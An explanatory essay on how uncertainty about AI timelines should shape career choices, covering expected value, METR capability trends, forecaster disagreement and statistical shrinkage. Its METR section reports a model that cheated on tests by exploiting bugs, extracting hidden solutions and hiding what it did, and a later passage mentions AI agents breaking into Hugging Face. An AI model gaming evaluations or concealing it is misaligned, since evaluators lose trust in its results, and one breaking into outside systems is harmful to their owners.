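# When Indirect Effects Should Decide What to Work On Under Deep Uncertainty About AI

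## What are first-order and second-order considerations in choosing work?

People who want the development of artificial intelligence (AI) to go well can, for example, study how to make AI systems do what their builders intend, advise governments, or recruit or fund others to do such work. The choice depends partly on forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive. If it is close, work that takes ten years to produce results may come too late, and if it is far off, a hurried project may address systems that nobody will still be using. Side effects also matter to the choice, since a job changes the person who does it and the people around them. In a talk he gave while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton Barratt (2017) made "what to work on?" his central question and asked how uncertainty about AI should affect the answer. He offered a way to frame the question but left it open.

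People argue most about when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they give to different arrival dates. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists some signs that AI is transformative: it could take over from humanity if its goals differed from those its makers intended, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord picks this threshold because it matters most for planning, as plans that come to fruition after it are likely to go badly off course.

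### One choice, two kinds of reason

Suppose a researcher has two offers. One is a job, starting next month, drawing up detailed plans for reducing AI risk with existing techniques. The other is a doctorate, after which she hopes to found a new research field. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) lists such plans among the most valuable work on short timelines. Ord lists doctorates and new fields among the things that have large benefits, but only after several years, and he thinks shorter-term options beat most of these if only the next three years count. So the job helps most if transformative AI arrives within three years, and the doctorate if it arrives later.

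A first-order consideration is an inference about which work would help directly, based on where AI is heading. For example, one person might reason that transformative AI is probably two years away, so somebody has to write plans for it now. Another might reason that it is probably fifteen years away, so the findings of a new field will come in time to help. They reach different conclusions, but both start with a forecast, use it to identify a problem, and then look for work that would help with that problem.

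A second-order consideration is a reason based on the indirect effects of choosing the work. Some of these effects change what the researcher can do later. The doctorate would give her research skill and a credential, and the job would give her contacts and perhaps some savings. Assets like these, which make a person's later work more effective, are called career capital.

She would also learn something from either option. Six months in the job might show her that the existing techniques do not work, and a year of the doctorate might show her that she is bad at independent research. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, which is how much better she expects her choices to be after learning something than before.

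The remaining indirect effects come through other people's work. If she founds a field, others will do most of the work in it. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to start. It now has hundreds of practitioners. The job has such effects too, because, as Forethought notes, direct work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community, which could turn to other problems if there turns out to be more time.

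The distinction sorts reasons without ranking them, and both offers come with reasons of each sort. *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* (MichaelStJules, 2021) started a forum discussion about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes granted there that direct and indirect effects are equally important if outcomes are what one cares about, and MichaelStJules also saw no difference in principle. On that view, a harm that the researcher averts through a student counts for as much as one she averts herself. MichaelStJules raised one practical reason to give indirect effects less weight, which is that longer causal chains are more fragile and more likely to have overlooked effects in the opposite direction.

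### Expected value, and odds that nobody can agree on

People usually weigh an uncertain choice by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The example here has only two outcomes, early arrival and late arrival, and for now counts only direct effects. The units are arbitrary and the figures are made up.

| | Transformative AI within three years | Transformative AI later |
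|---|---|---|
| Job | 10 | 2 |
| Doctorate | 1 | 5 |

If the researcher puts the chance of early arrival at 20%, the job has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 and the doctorate has 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2, so she should take the doctorate. At 30%, the figures are 4.4 and 3.8, so she should take the job. The two options tie at 25%.

Real forecasts fall on both sides of that line. In his Forethought essay, Ord gives an 80% interval for transformative AI of 3 to 100 years, which leaves about a 10% chance that it arrives in under 3 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a distribution from which Ord reads off a 28% chance during the current US presidential term, roughly the same three years. The comparison is rough because Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is not quite Ord's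 event. Still, according to this table, Ord's forecast favours the doctorate and Kokotajlo's favours the job.

As an indirect effect, the training she gets from the doctorate might be worth one extra unit, but only if transformative AI comes late, because otherwise she has no time to use it. The 5 in the table would then become a 6, the tie would move up to about 31%, and the doctorate would be the better choice under Kokotajlo's forecast too. Or the field she founds might mostly help companies build dangerous systems sooner, which would subtract one unit. The 5 would then become a 4, the tie would drop to about 18%, and someone at 20% should switch from the doctorate to the job. A modest indirect effect can therefore settle the choice, and whether it is positive or negative matters as much as how large it is.

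All these calculations take a probability as given. A gambler at a roulette table can reasonably do that, since the wheel has 37 pockets and 18 of them are red. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for chances that people can calculate this way. Deep uncertainty, by contrast, is a state in which people cannot agree on, or justify, the model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also covers disagreement about how to value the outcomes.

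AI meets every part of this description. There is no agreed model of how AI progress might feed on itself. It could do so through better software, better chip design or more chip production, and Forethought expects those loops to run at different speeds. People also disagree about the probabilities. Ord compares the forecasts of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, while Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Individual forecasts are also very uncertain. Ord looked at a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI had summarised in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide.

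In January 2017, Cotton Barratt asked when the first artificial general intelligence would be built, whether industry, government or academia would build it, what technologies it would use, how many major research groups there would be, and whether there would be arms races. Large language models and the transformer, the design they are based on, did not yet exist. His audience could have put a probability on "some technology not yet invented", but they could hardly have worked out which jobs would help with it.

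### Two other meanings of "second-order"

The term "second-order" already has a different use in decision theory. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) apply it to the choice, made in advance, of a strategy for avoiding ordinary decisions or making them less burdensome. This is, loosely, deciding how to decide, although they point out that "decisions about decisions" does not exactly capture it. The version published in *Ethics* in 1999 lists rules, presumptions, standards, delegation, small steps and simply picking. They judge a strategy by how much it relieves the decision-maker, how much it burdens others and how many mistakes it allows. If the researcher resolves to do whatever her old supervisor advises, she has delegated, and the supervisor now has to do the thinking. If she flips a coin, nobody has to think, but the coin may be wrong more or less often.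 Both would be second-order decisions, but neither supplies a second-order consideration in the sense used here, because neither gives her any information about the effects of the job or the doctorate.

The other neighbouring idea is evidence about the reliability of one's own judgement. Philosophers now mostly call this higher-order evidence, but *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* records that Richard Feldman called it "second-order" evidence in 2005, a label that can cause confusion here. The standard example, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, is a pilot named Aisha. She calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and she is right about what the readings show. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed.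 She knows that pilots doing such sums at that altitude get them right only half the time. Many philosophers think she should lose confidence in her conclusion even though the altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but some disagree.

If the researcher found that her past forecasts about AI had been badly wrong, she would be in Aisha's position. She would have reason to trust her table less, and perhaps to apply shrinkage, which means moving a noisy estimate towards what she would have expected without it. She would not have a reason to prefer the doctorate.

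### The naive argument

She might be tempted to go further and conclude that, because she cannot predict AI, she should choose based on indirect effects, such as the skills she would gain, what she would find out and the field she might build. These could easily lead her to choose the doctorate.

The premise has some force. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) compares AI with climate change. Climate risk analysts have reasonably valid models and a record of the effects of past temperature changes. People who analyse the risk from AI with the wrong goals have fuzzy analogies, abstract arguments, the behaviour of present systems, which may differ greatly from later ones, and the single case of human evolution. At least one experienced grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser of the foundation Open Philanthropy, has ended up close to the naive conclusion. MichaelStJules quotes him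 as reporting that whenever he investigated an AI-related project, he found it "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive", so he did almost entirely "meta" work, such as creating knowledge and talent pipelines.

But "cannot predict" is too broad, because someone who cannot predict when an event will happen may still know enough to choose what to do. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. She cannot predict the eruption, but it would be irresponsible of her to carry on as though it will not happen. Similarly, a researcher who puts early arrival at 20% and one who puts it at 30% can both say that they do not know when transformative AI will come, yet the advice in the table differs for the two.

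But if she really has no usable probability, some of the other grounds for her choice are also unreliable, because they depend on the same forecast. Career capital from a doctorate is worth having only if there are years left to use it. Someone who says she has no idea when transformative AI will arrive, but picks the doctorate for the career capital, is implicitly guessing that she will have those years.

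Indirect effects also add their own uncertainties. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* gives the example of Open Philanthropy's early support for OpenAI, worth millions of dollars, which may have raised the risk of extinction by helping to establish a company with unclear moral aims. Such harm is easy to miss even afterwards. The Centre for Effective Altruism can count the new connections people report at its conferences, but bgarfinkel observes that there is always a risk that these numbers miss negative indirect effects.

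Whatever makes the researcher a poor forecaster of AI may also make her a poor forecaster of much else. Thin air would have impaired any calculation Aisha attempted at that altitude, not just one about fuel. Joshua DiPaolo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, calls higher-order evidence "object-independent" for this reason. If the researcher distrusts her view of AI because the subject is new and the experts disagree, she has much the same reasons to distrust her view of how a new research field will affect AI over fifteen years. At the extreme, she would face cluelessness, with no justified view on which of the two offers has the better total consequences.

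Muehlhauser's move to talent pipelines illustrates the difficulty. If he cannot tell whether AI projects help or harm, it is hard to see how he can tell whether training more people to run them helps. Those people may know more by the time they have to choose, but expecting this is also a prediction about AI, since it assumes that they will learn this before the transformation happens.

Still, some indirect effects are easier to predict than the date of transformative AI. A year of practice will probably make the researcher a better programmer, and Forethought thinks that many strategies do some good across a range of timelines. The naive argument can therefore be repaired, but only by adding the premise that she knows the indirect effects of her choice better than the direct ones. In the exchange with MichaelStJules, Byrnes considers a case where this premise fails. A project would directly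 reduce an important known risk, and all anyone can say about its indirect effects is that the world is complicated and anything could happen. Byrnes would go ahead with the project.

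## How far can capability trends tell someone what to work on?

The researcher with two offers wants to know whether transformative AI will arrive within three years. The best measurements she has are of what AI systems can do now. If the measured trend continues, she can estimate when AI will reach some capability, such as doing a year of software work unaided. To choose a job, she also has to work out how that capability will change the world, which problem will then most stand in the way of a good outcome, and how much one more person could do about it. She has good evidence for the trend, but the evidence gets weaker at each later step.

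### Measuring the trend

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. Such a curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where t is the human time, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

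A two-hour horizon therefore measures how difficult a task is. The model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so someone who knew it well would need less time. The model's success rate varies widely even among tasks of similar length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third.

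According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The faster figure depends partly on which tasks METR uses, since its earlier, smaller set gave 109 days for the same period. When METR changed the set, its estimate of the horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

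But the evidence for the speed-up extends beyond METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures.

The newest models have become harder to measure. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, is 5 to 66 hours. For the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's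 new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

Cheating made it hard to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same setup. Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts the attempts that involved cheating as failures, which is its usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. If METR discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval that R&D World gives as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

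On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a new set of tasks, some far longer and some more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes its figures from another outlet, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is between the two rates from January.

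The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the researcher would mainly be extrapolating a trend in work that a computer can check.

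### From a trend to a date

Suppose she wants to know when AI will succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow 125-fold from 16 hours, which is about seven doublings. These take 1.7 years at 89 days each, or 3.7 years at 196 days each. Counting from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, the two dates are around January 2028 and January 2030. The November figures give a date in between, in the summer of 2028, because the horizon would need between five and six doublings, at 3.6 months each, to grow from a 40-hour week to 2,000 hours.

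The starting point matters about as much as the rate. The interval for Mythos Preview spans 2.7 doublings, or eight months at the faster rate and nearly a year and a half at the slower one. The lowest and highest values for Sol are 4.6 doublings apart, or two and a half years at the slower rate.

These calculations also assume that the growth rate will hold. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post prompted by *Time Horizon 1.1*, predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable part of companies' spending on computing. If the November figure is right, growth has not slowed much so far.

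Real work may require a larger correction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research. At OpenAI, AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusts for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

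That gap need not cause much delay. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about a year and a half at the November rate, and Naam notes that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly. His more serious objection is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than would be expected from the benchmark trend.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This is fast progress, but the agents still fail more than half the time at both lengths. If growth on real work stays slower than on benchmarks, the date for a year-long task could slip by much more than two years, though a few months of data from one company cannot establish that it will.

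### Where forecasters part company

Forecasters who can all see this trend still differ by decades, partly because they are forecasting different events. In November the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its first milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a more demanding event, and Ord's essay for Forethought is about transformative AI.

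| Forecast | Event | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 |

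Different definitions cannot explain all of the spread. Ord shows that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave very different median forecasts in 2023 for the same question, which was when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. The doubling time cannot explain it either, since replacing 89 days with 196 moved the date in the example by only two years. Most of the disagreement must be about things the trend line leaves out, such as whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to messier ones, and whether AI will speed up its own development.

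METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides new evidence on the last of these. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, with access to data on unreleased models, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a measured figure of 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If each gain makes the next one come sooner, the dates move up very quickly. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

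METR attaches many warnings to the result. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that more spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

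An earlier METR experiment gave much weaker results. Six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a method that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The best, Opus 4.8, sped it up by about 1.5%. METR estimated that AI was cheaper than human labour only for budgets of at most $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. But the experiment covered only one task, and volunteers had already found the easy gains.

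A person can accept every number on METR's chart and still be unsure how strong the feedback will be or how fast adoption will go. Someone who expects strong feedback can forecast 2027 even with the slower doubling time, while someone who expects weak feedback and slow adoption can forecast 2045 even with the faster one.

### Does disagreement call for a broad forecast?

Ord thinks people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad probability distribution. Anyone who confidently picks a narrow range of years has to believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. Among true peers, he says, the other person sees more clearly half the time. He adds that the experts' own forecasts are broad. For example, when Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only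 a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord suggests that a mix of the three forecasts from 2023 would be a reasonable choice.

This is a good argument against a narrow range, but it does not lead to Ord's own distribution. Suppose the researcher treats two forecasters as peers and weights them equally. One gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years, as Ord does. The other gives 50%, the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range for AI that can automate all white-collar work. Her average is 30%. The job and the doctorate tied at 25% in the earlier table, so she should now take the job, even though she has followed Ord's advice. The average is rough because the two events differ and Lifland and colleagues' deadline is nearer than three years. But it shows that combining forecasts can raise the estimated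 chance of early arrival as well as lower it.

Ord's premise also holds only if the disagreement survives new evidence. Within five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5, which suggests that many of the older long forecasts had gone out of date. If she mixes forecasts, she should use current ones. Kokotajlo's 27% by 2028, for example, is out of date, since he and his colleagues now give at least 35% to a very similar event before 2028.

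Still, people disagreed about timelines even after the November evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks the shift towards shorter timelines is right but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, and he worries that some people are overreacting. Disagreement like this supports Ord's case because it persists among people who have seen the same report.

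The independence of the forecasts also matters. The AI Futures forecasters share a model and relied heavily on a single METR report, so agreement among six of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among six people who made their forecasts independently. The same is true of any survey whose respondents have mostly read each other's work. She would have to guess how independent the forecasts are when choosing her weights, and the weights determine whether she ends up above or below 25%.

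### How the forecasts have done

If some forecasters had much better records, she could treat them as more than peers. The *AI 2027* scenario is unusually easy to check because it contains many numbers. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

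The same forecasters then made the opposite error. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%, but even his version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues now infer a speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's assessment.

Other forecasters have mostly been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. When Cotra made her forecasts for 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, she felt that her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative, as she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. According to Zvi's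 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

These records give her some reason to discount late forecasts that rest on slow benchmark progress. They give her much less reason to discount the view that benchmark scores will rise quickly while the economy changes slowly. The errors are also small compared with the spread in the table. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. No forecast of transformative AI itself has yet been proved right, and such a forecast can be proved wrong only after its date has passed.

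### From a date to a job

Even if she knew when transformative AI would arrive, she would still need to know what the main problem would be at that point. That is easier to predict if the date is early. Ord expects 2028 to look much like the present, with the same US president and the same leading companies. If transformative AI came that soon, he would bet on a scenario in which one company recklessly lets AI systems build better AI systems. By 2035 the leading companies may have gone bust, China may have its own advanced chips or have invaded Taiwan, and unemployment may be in double digits. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2035 could still have very little idea which policies or techniques will be useful then.

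Even if trends point to superhuman AI arriving early, someone still has several problems to choose from. Lifland and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would make it incredibly urgent to pause or slow AI development, partly because companies are not on track to make such a system do what they intend, and partly because China could probably steal the method for training it. But the first reason could equally support working on alignment, and the second working on computer security. Choosing to work on a pause instead requires judging that this other work will not be finished in time. Zvi makes that judgement explicitly, writing that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well. METR's data cannot confirm or refute that judgement.

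The last step is to estimate the value of one more person, which may be lower if an urgent problem is already attracting plenty of people. At OpenAI, recorded work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, as the company hired people and existing researchers moved into the area. Growth sped up after the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If people there take the most useful tasks first, someone joining in October adds less than they would have in January, even though the problem has become more pressing. Ord expects safety and governance to be more neglected now than later, which favours direct work now. The value of one more person also depends on personal fit, or how well they would do a particular job compared with their other options, which a capability trend doesn't show.

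The trends are informative enough for some choices. If she plans to spend two years writing software that a computer can test, she should expect AI to do much of it before she finishes, whether the doubling time is 89 days or 196. OpenAI's figures help with more specific choices, since its agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Designing evaluations looks safer for now, given how METR's staff judged the models' attempts.

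The trends also rule out a plan that works only if AI stays roughly the same for a decade. Zvi would also reject a plan that assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. Neither objection rules out slow projects, which Ord thinks people in the field underrate.

Neither of her offers is ruled out this way. At Ord's 10% she should take the doctorate, but at 35%, the lowest figure Lifland and colleagues give, she should take the job, even if she counts the extra unit for training that moved the tie to 31%. To choose between those two numbers, she has to decide how much AI progress will speed up further AI research and how soon the effects will reach the rest of the world. She couldn't work out either from the doubling time, even if she knew it exactly.

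## How uncertain must a direct estimate be before indirect effects outweigh it?

Suppose the researcher leans towards early arrival, so the job looks better than the doctorate on direct effects. It looks worse on indirect effects, mainly because she would miss the training. She doesn't fully trust either judgement, so to weigh them she needs to work out how much to trust each. Statisticians have a standard method for this.

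### Correcting a noisy estimate

A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably no better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses this example in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) to argue against ranking charities by their estimated value while ignoring how reliable the estimates are. He notes that the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66. Under that rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores about 3.97, and a beer with a hundred scores about 4.88.

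The researcher has no reviews to count, so she needs a more general version of the rule. Let v be the job's true direct advantage over the doctorate, which is negative if the doctorate is better. Before making her estimate, she has no reason to favour either option, so her belief about v (her prior) is a bell curve, or normal distribution, centred on zero. Its standard deviation, t, measures how much the true advantage varies in choices like this one, and v lies within t of zero about two-thirds of the time. Her estimate, x, equals v plus an error that also follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation s.

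Under Bayes' rule, her best guess at v is then a weighted average of 0 and x. Each weight is one divided by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

corrected estimate = (0/t² + x/s²) / (1/t² + 1/s²) = x · t²/(t² + s²)

Dario Amodei wrote up the mathematics of this adjustment for GiveWell. Someone estimating one option's advantage over another should halve her estimate if its typical error is as large as the typical true advantage, and cut it to a tenth if the error is three times as large. This holds even if her method is unbiased, because ordinary advantages are much more common than huge ones. A very high estimate from a rough method most likely reflects an ordinary advantage and a large error in that option's favour.

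### Where the decision switches

Suppose she estimates that the job's direct effects are 10 units better than the doctorate's. True direct differences have a standard deviation of 5, and her errors have a standard deviation of 15. The correction factor is 25/(25 + 225), or a tenth, so the estimate shrinks to 1.0. She also estimates that the job's indirect effects are 3 units worse. True indirect differences and her errors about them both have a standard deviation of 3, so this estimate shrinks by half, to 1.5. After both corrections, the job is 0.5 units worse overall, so she should choose the doctorate, even though her original direct estimate was more than three times as large as the indirect one.

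If her errors about the indirect effects rise to 6, the factor for them falls to 9/(9 + 36), or a fifth. The indirect disadvantage shrinks to 0.6, and she should take the job.

Indirect effects therefore determine her choice when they favor the other option and are larger than the direct effects after correction. If they favor the same option, she has nothing to weigh. If the corrected size of the indirect effect, c, is smaller than x, the choice switches when the error in the direct estimate reaches t·√(x/c − 1). This threshold is about 11.9 when c is 1.5 and about 19.8 when c is 0.6.

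| Direct estimate | Corrected | Indirect estimate | Corrected | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, error 5 | 5.0 | −3, error 3 | −1.5 | Job |
| 10, error 15 | 1.0 | −3, error 3 | −1.5 | Doctorate |
| 10, error 15 | 1.0 | −3, error 6 | −0.6 | Job |
| 30, error 15 | 3.0 | −3, error 3 | −1.5 | Job |
| 10, error 30 | 0.27 | −3, error 12 | −0.18 | Job |

Whether indirect effects outweigh a direct estimate depends on how reliable the two estimates are relative to each other and how large they are, so there is no fixed threshold of uncertainty. With errors of 30 and 12, the researcher knows almost nothing about either effect, and the job still comes out slightly ahead. General doubt about her own judgement, like the pilot Aisha's, need not change the choice either. If such doubt doubles both errors in the case where the doctorate won, to 30 and 6, the corrected values are 0.27 for the job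 and 0.60 for the doctorate, so the doctorate still wins.

With an error of 11.9, her corrected estimate of the job's direct advantage is 1.5, with a remaining standard deviation of about 4.6. She would therefore think there was about a 37% chance that the job was directly worse than the doctorate. Someone choosing work on AI can easily be that unsure, given how widely the forecasts differ.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

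The researcher probably considered several problems, such as alignment, computer security and a pause, and picked the one where her work seemed to matter most. This gives her another reason to distrust the estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the option they choose is likely to be one whose value was overestimated.

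If three options are all worth zero and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 on average, all of it error. With thirty such options, it will be about 2. Luke Muehlhauser explained this result to a wider audience in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

When the options' true values differ, the expected disappointment is smaller, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. The following year they corrected an error in their simulation, which raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one unit apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 for true values two units apart.

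The curse makes the optimizer's estimates too optimistic, but the decisions need not be wrong, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In the same simulation, with true values one unit apart, a person who follows the highest estimate still finds the best option 73% of the time. If all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, the researcher should shrink them all by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to value the chosen option accurately or to minimise regret. The researcher mainly needs to avoid the wrong choice, so a bias that inflates her estimates of both offers equally would do her little harm.

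Unequal reliability is a much bigger problem. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated thirty charitable programmes whose true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the fifteen "grounded" programmes and 200 for the fifteen "speculative" ones. An evaluator who took the highest estimate picked a speculative programme 93% of the time, and a grounded one would usually have been better. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives.

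Shrinkage did better still: the evaluator picked a grounded programme 90% of the time and chose correctly between the top two about 75% of the time. The formula gives a factor of 0.8 for the grounded programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative programme needs an estimate four times as high to compete. As titotal points out, the evaluator should not discount options simply for being uncertain. If one kind of programme's true effects vary twice as much as another's and its errors are also twice as large, both kinds get the same factor.

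Some indirect benefits of direct work on AI, such as programming skill, are less speculative than the work itself, but others, such as the long-run effects of founding a field, are also speculative. The optimizer's curse can therefore affect the researcher's estimates of indirect effects too. If she lists twenty ways in which the doctorate might help and bases her choice on the most impressive one, she has again selected the highest of a set of noisy estimates. Using intuition instead of numbers doesn't protect her. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) finds the same combination of uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option in a grant-maker's informal comparison of funding opportunities.

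### One long argument or several short ones

The direct case for the job is a chain of reasoning from an arrival date for AI to a problem, then to what one more person could add. Karnofsky calls this sequence thinking in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds a single model of the world, puts a best guess into each part and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one favours, and gives more weight to perspectives that are less likely to change with further study.

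Karnofsky worries that one bad step can ruin the result of sequence thinking. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for signing up for cryonics (freezing one's body in the hope of later revival), which has ten steps that Hanson thinks are each 50% to 80% likely. If the probability of one step should have been one in 100,000, the final estimate is far too high. Overlooked steps also usually make a plan look better than it is, since each is one more thing that has to go right.

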